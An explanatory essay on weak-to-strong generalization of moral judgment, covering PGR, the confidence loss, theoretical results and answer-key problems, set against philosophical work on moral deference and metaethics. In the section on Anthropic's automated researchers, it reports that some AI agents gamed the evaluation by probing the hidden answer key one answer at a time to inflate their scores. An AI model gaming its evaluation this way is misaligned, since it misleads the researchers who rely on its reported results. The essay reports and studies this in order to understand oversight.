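# Weak-to-Strong Generalization of Moral Judgment and the Problem of Moral Deference

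## What weak-to-strong training and moral deference are

Weak-to-strong generalization is the machine learning finding that a capable model trained on the faulty labels of a less capable supervisor can become more accurate than the supervisor. Moral deference, a subject in moral philosophy, is believing that an act is right or wrong because someone else says so. Weak-to-strong generalization has been studied under that name only since 2023, while the work on moral deference comes mostly from the past two decades. The two literatures are separate, but both are relevant when a model is trained on moral judgments.

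Suppose a company pays a few hundred people to read 40,000 short descriptions of conduct and mark each one "wrong" or "not wrong". Some of the descriptions are hard to judge and some of the labellers are careless, so perhaps one label in five is mistaken. The company trains a large language model on the labels, and someone then enters a new case. A woman promised her dying brother that none of his money would reach his estranged son, and she now learns that the son cannot pay for an operation he needs. Nearly all the labellers think it would be wrong for her to break the promise, but the model outputs "not wrong".

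Whether the model gets such cases right more often than the labellers do is a question of accuracy, which researchers can measure if they have an answer key, a set of labels that they treat as correct. A separate question is whether the labellers should accept the model's verdict on the promise when they cannot see why it is right. A good record for the model would be relevant to this question but would not settle it. A labeller could grant that the model errs less often than she does and still think that she has to work out for herself what a promise to a dying man is worth.

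### The three-step experiment

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting it after each error. The model then knows a lot about the world, including how people argue about right and wrong, but it does not readily do what a user asks. The second stage, fine-tuning, is a much shorter round of training on examples of the task itself. Each example has a label, the answer the developers want. For the 40,000 descriptions, the label is "wrong" or "not wrong".

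Much fine-tuning depends on people who can tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) examines what happens when people can't. In its example, an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code that no human reviewer could reliably declare safe to run. People who rated such work would be weak supervisors of a model stronger than themselves. This situation is hard to study directly, because researchers who can't assess a model's answers can't score them either. The team, all then at OpenAI, therefore built an analogy in which a small model stands in for the people and a large model for the superhuman system. The researchers know the correct answers but withhold them from the large model during training. The experiment has three steps.

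1. They make a *weak supervisor* by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels. The small model then labels a fresh batch of examples and gets a good many of them wrong.
2. They make a *strong student* by fine-tuning a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tune the same large model separately on correct labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its labels are sound.

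The researchers then score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against the answer key. If the student scores higher than its supervisor, they have weak-to-strong generalization, and Burns and colleagues found it in nearly every setting they tried. To say how much of the possible gain the student has made, they use a ratio called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

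If a supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor, 1 when it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes, and negative when it does worse than the supervisor. Because PGR is a ratio, it does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, although the student has gained only one point.

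A higher score also does not settle any particular disagreement. At the same percentages, the supervisor would get 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and the student 750. Exactly one of them is right wherever they differ, so the student must be right in 150 more of the disagreements than the supervisor. If they differ on 250 questions, the student is right on 200 and the supervisor on 50. If they differ on 450, the student is right on 300 and the supervisor on 150, which is one in three. Labellers who knew only that the model had outscored them would have some reason to take its verdict on the promise seriously, but they would not yet know how strong a reason.

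Small models are convenient stand-ins for people. Researchers can pair any weak model with any strong one, on any task that has a dataset and a measure of performance, and they get results quickly because they don't have to recruit anyone. Burns and colleagues ran the comparison on chess puzzles, on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and on two-way choices made from 22 language datasets, some of which are about ethics.

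The stand-in is imperfect, and Burns and colleagues name two ways it may make the method look better than it is. A large model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Its training data also includes human-level answers to many of the test tasks, or similar ones, but may include no superhuman answers to anything. They suggest that later experiments could use labels from people who are poor at the task, such as eight- or nine-year-olds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and the student's training objective.

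### Moral testimony, and deferring to it

Moral testimony is telling someone that an act is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it pure when it comes without supporting reasons, and gives the example of a friend who says that eating animals is wrong but doesn't explain why. Trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer seems unobjectionable, but many philosophers find it odd to trust her about whether eating them is wrong. Pessimists and optimists about moral testimony disagree about whether there is actually a problem with such trust.

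A person can hear moral testimony without deferring to it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deferring as both forming and sustaining a belief because someone else holds it. If a friend's remark prompts a man to think about an act and he comes to see for himself why it is wrong, he is no longer deferring to her, because his belief now rests on reasons he has found, even if he would never have found them without her remark.

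Deference can be impure or pure. For example, a man plans to give his confused elderly mother a sedative so that the household can sleep. Her doctor tells him that this would be wrong, and he believes the doctor because she knows that the drug makes a fall likely and that his mother's bones are brittle. Had he known this, he would have reached the same conclusion unaided. His deference is impure (Howell's word is "empirical") because he lacks only medical knowledge. In a second case, he already knows everything the doctor knows about the drug. A friend who knows no more than he does says only that giving it would be wrong, and he believes her because he thinks she is the better judge of such things. This is pure moral deference. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, who drew the distinction, describes the deferrer as someone who treats the other person as having purely moral information that he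 lacks.

The two are harder to tell apart in practice than the definitions suggest. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, shows this with an example from Philip Nickel. A man asks his mother whether to lend rent money to a friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol, and she says he should wait until the friend gets his life together. Her answer is a bare moral verdict, but the son can assume that she cares about the same things he does, so he can treat it as evidence for the factual claim that the loan would keep the friend from facing his addiction. For a case without this ambiguity, Fletcher borrows McGrath's example about the death penalty. A person has every relevant fact that her adviser has, has thought the matter over carefully, and has no special reason to doubt her own judgment. She finds the death penalty permissible, or cannot decide, but then judges it impermissible solely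 because the adviser says so.

The labellers deciding about the promise are close to that position. They have read the same description as the model and reached the opposite view, but they can't be sure that the model's advantage, if it has one, is moral. Its output may depend on something it learned in pretraining about how such operations turn out or how bitterly families fight over estates. The son knows his mother well enough to guess the reasons for her answer, but the labellers don't know the model that well and can't tell from the words "not wrong" which kind of deference accepting its answer would be.

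Howell further divides the purer cases into derivative and foundational deference. In derivative deference, a person relies on someone else to apply values she already holds. For example, a woman who knows she values both honesty and respect for parents may ask her priest to help her weigh them when deciding whether to tell her parents the truth about how they raised her. In foundational deference, she adopts a value from the priest that she did not already hold. Howell finds impure deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling (more so if she cannot tell where the verdict came from) and foundational deference the most troubling. This division raises a similar difficulty, because the same output from a model trained on people's own labels could have two sources. The model might be applying their values more consistently than they manage to, in which case accepting its verdict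 would be derivative deference, or it might equally be applying a standard from its pretraining text that none of them holds.

People can also defer in action without deferring in belief. Howell's example is a husband who wears whichever shirt his wife recommends and forms no opinion about whether it looks best. Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, define deference in belief as believing a claim because one trusts the person who makes it, and deference in action as acting in accordance with her testimony and in response to it. They describe a man who is advised not to comment on a female colleague's appearance. He doubts that such comments are always wrong but follows the advice to protect himself. The woman in the promise case could likewise pay for her nephew's operation because of the model's output while believing that she was doing wrong, or she could come to believe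 that breaking the promise was permissible. A reason to act on the output, such as how bad a mistake would be, need not be a reason to change her belief.

### Where the two subjects meet

In the experiment, the researchers can always check answers against correct labels. But Burns and colleagues designed the method for tasks that people cannot evaluate, and they acknowledge that such tasks will have no correct labels. Without those labels, nobody can train the ceiling model or compute a PGR. People would have only the student's output and any explanation that came with it.

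A good explanation can remove the need to defer. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute accept moral advice that the listener assesses for herself, and if the labellers followed the model's reasons about the promise and found them convincing, they would be judging the case themselves. They would need to defer when the explanation was missing, too hard to follow, or unconvincing to a competent reader. These are also the cases in which a model that had surpassed its labellers would be most useful to them. So the better the method works on moral questions, the more often people will have only the model's word for the answer. If the model's advantage lies in moral judgment rather than factual knowledge, taking its word is pure moral deference. Philosophers have started to test their theories against this possibility. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk given in August, McGrath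 (2026) compares rival accounts of what is wrong with such deference by how well they handle cases of artificial moral advisors.

Deference in action could spread much further than deference in belief. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision will one day produce superhuman safety classifiers or superhuman reward models, which score other models' outputs during training, and that developers could use these to align superhuman systems. If such a reward model scored outputs on ethical grounds, its developers would act on a huge number of moral verdicts that no person had considered, let alone believed. In the philosophers' examples, by contrast, one person takes advice from one friend or priest and can at least ask a further question.

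## How a model can outdo the labels it was trained on

A strong student that matched its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat every one of its supervisor's mistakes and get the same score. Burns and colleagues agree that, with unlimited training data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor only if it fails to reproduce some of the labels, mainly the wrong ones. This could happen for two main reasons. Random mistakes in the labels may average out over many cases, or the student may already have the right concept from pretraining, so that the labels only need to identify it.

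### Averaging out

Suppose 1,000 moral cases follow a simple rule: breaking a promise is wrong unless the person it was made to has agreed to let it go. Someone labels every case correctly and then flips 200 labels at random, which leaves the labels 80% accurate. A student model that learns the rule will disagree with the labels only on those 200 cases, so it will be 100% accurate when scored against the correct answers.

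A student trained only to agree with the labels can still arrive at the true rule, because that rule fits even the faulty labels better than a rival rule does. A rival might give the wrong answer in 100 of the 1,000 cases, say because it ignores whether anyone agreed to let the promise go. It would disagree with about 180 flipped labels among the 900 cases it gets right and about 80 unflipped labels among the 100 it gets wrong. That makes about 260 disagreements, against 200 for the true rule. More generally, a rule that errs on a fraction e of the cases disagrees with about 0.2 + 0.6e of the labels, which is lowest when e is zero.

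A student could fit the labels even better by memorising the 200 flipped ones. It would then agree with all 1,000 labels but be only 80% accurate. Large models can do this, but 200 unrelated exceptions take longer to learn than one rule, and fine-tuning is short. Burns and colleagues went through their language data only twice.

Voting works in a similar way. If nine labellers each judge a case correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. A company can rarely afford nine labels for each of 40,000 descriptions. But a student can pool the labels of similar cases, so nine descriptions of broken promises with one label each can provide much of the benefit of nine labels on one description.

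In a small experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal features. For labels, they used the correct answers to a set of science questions, with enough flipped at random to match a weak model's accuracy. The classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels. Real supervisors don't make mistakes at random, though, and a student model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

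Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can correct some mistakes that are not random. In their account, a wrongly labelled case has neighbours, cases similar enough that the student tends to give them the same answer. If most of the neighbours have correct labels, the student can't copy the mistake without getting them wrong too, so it fits the labels best overall by not copying it.

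The student's representation of cases determines which ones count as neighbours. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two crude rules label reviews containing "incredible" as positive and reviews containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only registers which words occur can reproduce these rules exactly and learn nothing more, but one that starts from a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences improves on the rules and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

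Nearly all the labellers said that breaking the promise to the dying brother was wrong, so a vote among them would not have produced the student's answer, "not wrong". Averaging over similar cases might have. Suppose the student groups this promise with others that would do terrible harm to a third person if kept, and the labellers mostly marked breaking those as "not wrong". The student would then apply the labellers' usual judgment to a case where they had departed from it. If the student groups it with ordinary broken promises, or if the labellers also answered "wrong" in all the similar cases, averaging would not lead the student to disagree with them.

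### Elicitation

Burns and colleagues put more weight on what the student learned before seeing any labels. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of many concepts, or ways of answering. When someone gives the model some examples and a new question, the probability of an answer is:

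P(answer) = sum over concepts of P(answer | question, concept) × P(concept | examples)

The first factor comes from pretraining, while the examples affect only the second. An example can therefore contain a factual mistake and still raise the probability of the right concept. Somerstep and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, Falcon 7B, which they told to answer questions as a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered like a pirate but wrongly named John Wayne. The researchers then put several of its pirate answers into a prompt for the stronger GPT-3.5 and asked the same question. GPT-3.5 also answered like a pirate, but correctly named Paul Newman.

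Direct fine-tuning on the pirate answers worked less well. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for words that rhyme with "instruct", it offered to help in pirate talk but gave no rhymes, although the original model had no trouble with the question. Somerstep and colleagues therefore recommend putting a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt, having the strong model answer the remaining training questions afresh, and fine-tuning it on those new answers. They prove that this avoids the limits of direct fine-tuning, assuming the model already has the desired concept. Their pessimism about direct fine-tuning is compatible with the theory of Lang and colleagues because the two theories describe different mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues consider a supervisor whose bias affects its answers throughout, so there are no correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh a mistake.

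There is some direct evidence that labels draw out concepts a model already has. On many of the language tasks Burns and colleagues examined, their largest models did about as well with five worked examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning. The team also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. With correct labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks, and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, so training on faulty labels had made the correct concept more salient.

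An experiment with images makes it less likely that the student merely remembered answers that people had written online. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from unlabelled images and so had no answers to remember. The newer model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which means it recovered about 40% of the gap.

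The concept the student would draw on is harder to identify for moral labels. Pretraining text contains many standards that would agree with most of the company's 40,000 labels, including what the law forbids, what advice columnists condemn and what causes suffering. These standards give different verdicts in cases like the promise, and the labels may be too imprecise to single one out. Accepting the student's verdict would be what Howell calls derivative deference if the student improved by averaging out label errors, but it could be foundational deference if the student improved through elicitation. PGR does not distinguish these two cases.

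### What OpenAI found

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues released the experiments that started this line of research, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The results of plain fine-tuning on weak labels varied a lot by task.

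| Task | What the student had to predict | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | a yes-or-no answer, for example whether an answer to a science question is correct | typically about half, with GPT-4 as student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | the best next move | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
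| Reward modelling | which of two chatbot responses a person preferred | roughly 10%, almost never above 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess. Training in steps, with the small model labelling data for a medium one and the medium one labelling data for a large one, helped in chess but brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

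Reward modelling is the task closest to human preference, so its PGR of 10% is reason for caution about training moral judgment this way. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why the result differs from those on the language tasks. One possibility is that what people prefer in a chatbot's answer is less salient to a pretrained model than whether a sentence is grammatical. In support of this, PGR rose by roughly 10–20% when the team first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without telling it which responses people had preferred. Careless raters are a less likely explanation, at least if their carelessness affected only the scoring. If a random tenth of the labels in the answer key were wrong, all the differences between scores would shrink by the same factor, and PGR, a ratio of those differences, would stay the same.

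Moral labeling partly resembles both kinds of task. Nearly all the relevant pretraining text agrees on whether it is wrong to rob a blind man, so even a few faulty labels should be enough to draw that answer out of the model. The promise case is more like choosing between a blunt, accurate response and a kind, vague one, because a person has to weigh competing considerations. Weak-to-strong training should do well on the first sort of case and poorly on the second, but this is a guess based on a single private dataset of chatbot preferences.

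The reward modelling experiment scored the student against people's preferences, which matters for ethics. Even if the student had recovered the whole gap, it would only have predicted those preferences as well as a large model trained on them directly, without showing better taste than the raters.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by changing what the student was trained to do. During training, a *loss* measures how far the student's answers are from the target, and the training procedure adjusts the student to make the loss smaller. Their confidence loss is, for each case:

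loss = (1 − α) × CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, h)

If the question is whether an act is wrong, the terms are as follows.

- s is the probability that the student gives to "wrong".
- w is the probability that the weak supervisor gives to "wrong".
- h is the student's own answer turned into a flat yes or no. It is 1 if s is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target.
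- α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The formula in effect trains the student towards a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.9 probability that breaking the promise is wrong, and the student, late in training, gives 0.2. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.9. With the confidence loss, if 0.2 is below the threshold, h is 0. When α is 0.75, the target is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.225, so the student can keep disagreeing with the supervisor and barely change its answer. Early in training α is close to zero, so the student can learn the task from the labels before its own answers begin to count.

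The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. (The starting figure is lower than the "about half" in the table, which Burns and colleagues give for a supervisor at GPT-2's level.) Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, and on some datasets it made little difference or did harm. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models on 21 language datasets. It found consistent weak-to-strong generalization, but of the modifications it tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed even possible signs of consistent improvement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers some theoretical support. It relates the student's expected gain to how far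 the student departs from its supervisor, and its analysis suggests that more confident predictions can make a gain more likely.

The loss strengthens whatever leaning the student has by the time α has risen, whether or not that leaning is correct. It helped on the language tasks because the large models' leanings were mostly correct. Someone who used it on moral cases would be assuming that a pretrained model's moral leanings are better than the labels.

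The threshold also assumes that about half the cases are "yes", because Burns and colleagues set t so that exactly half the cases in each batch come out that way. This was reasonable for their datasets, which they had balanced so that about half the correct answers were "yes". But nobody knows what share of the company's 40,000 descriptions show wrongdoing, and the share will depend on whether they came from a complaints hotline or from people's diaries. If 8 acts in a batch of 32 are really wrong, the threshold still marks 16 as wrong, so the loss pushes the student to condemn at least 8 permissible acts.

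For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong acts from the weak supervisor's own predictions. This would build the labellers' severity or leniency into the threshold, and even random mistakes would distort it. If 10% of the acts are wrong and one label in five is flipped at random, the labellers will mark 26% as wrong. A company could instead write its cases in matched pairs, one wrong and one not, but it would need to know the answers in advance. Moral theory doesn't supply a neutral figure either. On a demanding form of utilitarianism, it may be wrong to buy a new coat when the money could save a life, and a great many everyday acts would be wrong for the same reason. Most people would put the share far lower, so any choice of threshold takes some position on how many acts are wrong.

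### Anthropic's automated researchers

More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues handed the search for better methods to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used two small open Qwen models as supervisor and student, and asked them to judge which of two chat responses was better. This is the same kind of task as the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students did badly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

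Some of the agents' methods explicitly rely on averaging out or elicitation. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, favours training examples whose neighbours in the student's internal representation have the same weak label, and drops half of the data. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches inside the student, without using any labels, for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. The search doesn't determine which end means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. The supervisor contributes only that binary choice at this step, and the rest comes from the student.

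Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study in April, reports how well the methods carried over to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method depended heavily on what the strong model could do without training, which was much less for code.

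A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's announcement says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. They suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 could do. They had asked it only for a one-letter choice between two responses, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

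The PGR of 0.97 was also partly due to the answer key. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and learn something about the key from each score. Some agents abused this by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. But an honest agent that keeps whichever method scores best is also using the key, and Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a tuning set. A similar search for the best way to train moral judgment would need someone who could score the agents' moral answers. Without such a scorer, developers could only borrow a method that had worked on chat or mathematics, which the results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest is risky.

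### Whether anyone could tell that the student had gained

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask how much one can learn about a student's gain without correct labels. They study a simplified, linear student, which inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The supervisors' accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the student's gain. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

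They also construct two situations in which the cases, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are all the same and only the correct labels differ, so no one without those labels can tell the situations apart. In one, a student trained on a particular supervisor does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. Any procedure for telling whether the training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations, however many unlabelled cases it uses.

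Some correct labels can resolve this, and Li and Cai show that the number needed may be modest. However, the labels have to cover cases where supervisor and student disagree, because where they agree, they are equally right or equally wrong. The labellers can be certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but the model will almost surely agree with them. To find out whether it has improved on their judgment, they would need the right answer in cases where it contradicts them, such as the promise to the dying brother.

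## What counts as better moral judgment when there is no answer key

Anyone supplying the right answer about the promise must first decide what would make an answer right. Burns and colleagues could skip this step with chess, because the best move wins whatever the players think of it. On a moral question, the correct labels that define the strong ceiling and PGR could record at least four things: what the majority thinks, what moral experts think, what the labellers would think if they had all the facts and had reflected on them, or a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Choosing among them is a problem in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and what could make them true. The choice determines what it means for a model to judge better than its labellers, and whether it ever could.

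### The majority's verdict

The easiest way to make an answer key is to poll people. By that standard, a model judges better than a labeller if it matches the majority more often than she does. This is easy, since everyone has some unusual opinions and some careless moments, and a model trained on many people's labels can average them out. A model could even outdo the company's whole panel of labellers if the key came from the general population and the panel was a poor sample of it. But it could never outdo the majority, because any disagreement with the majority would count as a mistake.

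Cultural relativism supports this standard. In its simplest version, it holds that an act is wrong if most people in the relevant society disapprove of it. A familiar objection is that reformers would then always be mistaken. Someone who condemned slavery where most people accepted it would have been wrong until enough of her neighbours changed their minds. A relativist can reply that a society's standards are distinct from its members' verdicts. People in a society that values mercy may be misapplying that standard when nearly all of them say that the woman must let her nephew go without his operation. A model could then judge better than the majority by applying the shared standards more consistently, but a poll could no longer serve as the answer key, because it records only verdicts.

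People who reject relativism can still treat a majority opinion as evidence, but it is much weaker evidence when the voters' mistakes are not independent. People often share moral mistakes because they learn them from the same parents, churches and newspapers.

### The verdict of moral experts

A company that distrusted polls could pay moral philosophers, judges or hospital ethicists to write the answer key. A model would count as better than the labellers if it agreed with the experts more often than the labellers did, which is clearly possible. But nobody could use this key to show that the model was better than the experts.

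Choosing the experts is the harder problem. A person who knows little about chess can still find the best players by looking at who wins, but there is no similar way to find the best moral judges. A company that picked experts for their good verdicts would already need an answer key, and one that went by credentials would end up with experts who disagree. A follower of Kant may say that the woman must keep her word, while a utilitarian will ask which choice leaves people better off. Whoever picks the panel therefore has a large influence on the answer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, similarly points out that choosing an ethical theory for a system to follow is itself value-laden, even when developers don't make the choice explicitly. According to the review, theories that judge acts by their outcomes have thrived in machine learning,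 while working versions of virtue ethics are still at an early stage. This difference may only reflect which theories are easier to program.

Few philosophers think that an act is wrong *because* experts call it wrong. Experts have authority only if they are good at detecting something else, such as their community's code, what people would conclude on reflection, or a moral truth. Their verdict is therefore a proxy for one of these other standards.

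### What the labellers would conclude on reflection

Most people accept that some of their moral verdicts are mistaken and that more facts or more thought would correct them. Roderick Firth built a theory on this idea in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his account, an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. He has no personal stake in the matter, has no passions that favour one person over another, and reacts consistently, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know already what was right.

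The labellers read a few sentences about the promise. An ideal observer would know whether the son will survive the operation and why his father cut him off, and would picture the son's illness as clearly as the father's last days. By this standard, all the labellers could be wrong, and a model could judge better than any of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky starts from actual people rather than an imagined observer, and he wants the AI to act only where their extrapolated wishes agree. He uses "distance" for how far an extrapolated wish is from anything the person would now recognise as her own. The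 distance is short if the labellers have only overlooked a fact about the operation, because someone could point it out and they would see the answer for themselves. If the distance is great, no explanation would persuade them, and they could accept the verdict only by deferring.

Ideal-observer theories support this standard, and so do many forms of constructivism, the view that moral answers are correct because a suitable procedure of reasoning produces them. In John Rawls's procedure, for example, people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will occupy in society.

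On all of these views, reflection may not lead people to agree. Richard Brandt objected to Firth that two people could meet every condition and still disagree because of how they were brought up. If two labellers disagreed in this way, each would have her own answer key, and the same model could be a better judge than either of them by one key and a worse judge than either by the other. Choosing the conditions is also partly a moral decision. Some people would want an observer with no personal stake, while others would say that only a sister can appreciate what a promise to a dying brother demands.

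There is also the practical difficulty that nobody can collect labels from ideally informed people. A company can give its labellers more facts and more time, but it will not know how much closer this brings their labels to the ones ideally informed people would give.

### A truth independent of everyone's opinion

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or would think. On this view, a model's moral judgment is better if it is right more often. The labellers, the majority and the experts could all be mistaken, and on some versions of realism, so could people who had reflected perfectly. Realism therefore leaves the most room for a model to improve on human judgment.

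Realism also gives the least help in checking whether a model has improved. Realists have the same evidence as everyone else, which is arguments and their reactions to cases, and the model learned from text that people wrote. Li and Cai describe a pair of situations that have different correct labels, even though everyone's answers are the same in both. A realist is in a similar position because she believes that one set of labels is correct but cannot tell from the answers which one it is.

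A moral realist might answer that mathematicians have no answer key for unsolved problems either, yet can still recognise a proof. We can reasonably hope to recognise good moral reasoning in the same way when a model gives arguments, but the student in a weak-to-strong experiment usually gives only a label. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe independent truths but that there are no such truths, so they would say that no model can be a better judge in the realist's sense. A model could still be better informed or more consistent.

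### How the ETHICS benchmark got its labels

Researchers who need an answer key mostly use a version of the majority's verdict. The best-known example is ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 items that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The OpenAI study, which Collin Burns later co-led, took ethics tasks from ETHICS. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the items, and other workers relabelled them. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong.

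| Part of ETHICS | What the label records | Agreement needed to keep an example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality, short | whether the narrator clearly should not have done the act | 4 of 5 workers |
| Commonsense morality, long | the same, for Reddit posts | 95% of at least 100 votes |
| Justice | whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
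| Deontology | whether an excuse, or a duty that comes with a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | whether a character trait fits the person described | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | which of two experiences is more pleasant | a majority of 7 workers |

Several of these labels measure something other than right and wrong. The utilitarian ones rank scenarios by how pleasant they are for a typical American. Others mark whether an excuse is reasonable, and a reasonable excuse may still not be good enough. Even in the commonsense part, the alternative to "clearly wrong" is "not clearly wrong", which covers doubtful acts as well as innocent ones.

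Hendrycks and colleagues discarded examples that fell short of these thresholds. They also avoided asking workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts from the Reddit stories. One story they kept is by an unemployed engineer who spends each day in a library while his wife thinks he is at work, and the key marks him as clearly in the wrong. They also kept about 1,000 unlabeled posts on which voters had split roughly evenly, to test whether models could detect disagreement. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with similar categories, also omits examples on which evaluations were split.

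This is sensible for the team's purpose, which was to measure whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues state that ETHICS is not meant for dilemmas or for matters on which people differ significantly. The consensus also held up fairly well when English-speaking workers in India relabelled the short commonsense test examples. Their majority label matched the key 93.9% of the time, and the team suspects that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than different values.

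As a test of whether a model has surpassed people, though, the benchmark has a serious gap, because it leaves out most contested cases. A better judge would be most useful on these, since people already know what to do about the others. One of the topics the team avoided is capital punishment, which was McGrath's example of a question on which a person might defer. The filtering does let some contested cases through. If half of all workers would call an act wrong, at least four of the five asked will still agree 37.5% of the time, and chance decides which label they give.

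A model could also improve on people where they agree with each other and are mistaken. The thresholds keep these cases, and the key counts the shared mistake as the correct answer. Nearly all the labellers said "wrong" about the promise to the dying brother, so that case would easily pass the threshold, and the student would lose a mark for saying "not wrong" even if it were right.

### How the better judge gets the worse mark

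A crowd's answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no cases might be right in 900 of them, where "right" can mean right by any standard on which a majority can err. A model that copies every answer in the key is also right in 900 cases, but scores 100% against it. A second model is right in 970 cases, and its 30 mistakes all fall where the key is right. It scores only 87%, because it disagrees with the key in those 30 cases and in the 100 where the key is wrong.

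The score depends heavily on whether a model makes the same mistakes as the key:

| Model | Cases it gets right | Mistakes it shares with the key | Mistakes of its own | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the key | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Better judge, separate mistakes | 970 | 0 | 30 | 87% |
| Better judge, shared mistakes | 970 | 30 | 0 | 93% |
| Worse judge | 800 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

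When each case has only two possible answers, a model that is wrong where the key is wrong matches the key and gains a mark. This is why the model that is right in only 800 cases scores higher than one that is right in 970. Random mistakes in a key would, on average, only narrow the gaps between scores. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a prejudice most of the crowd shares, can put the worse model ahead.

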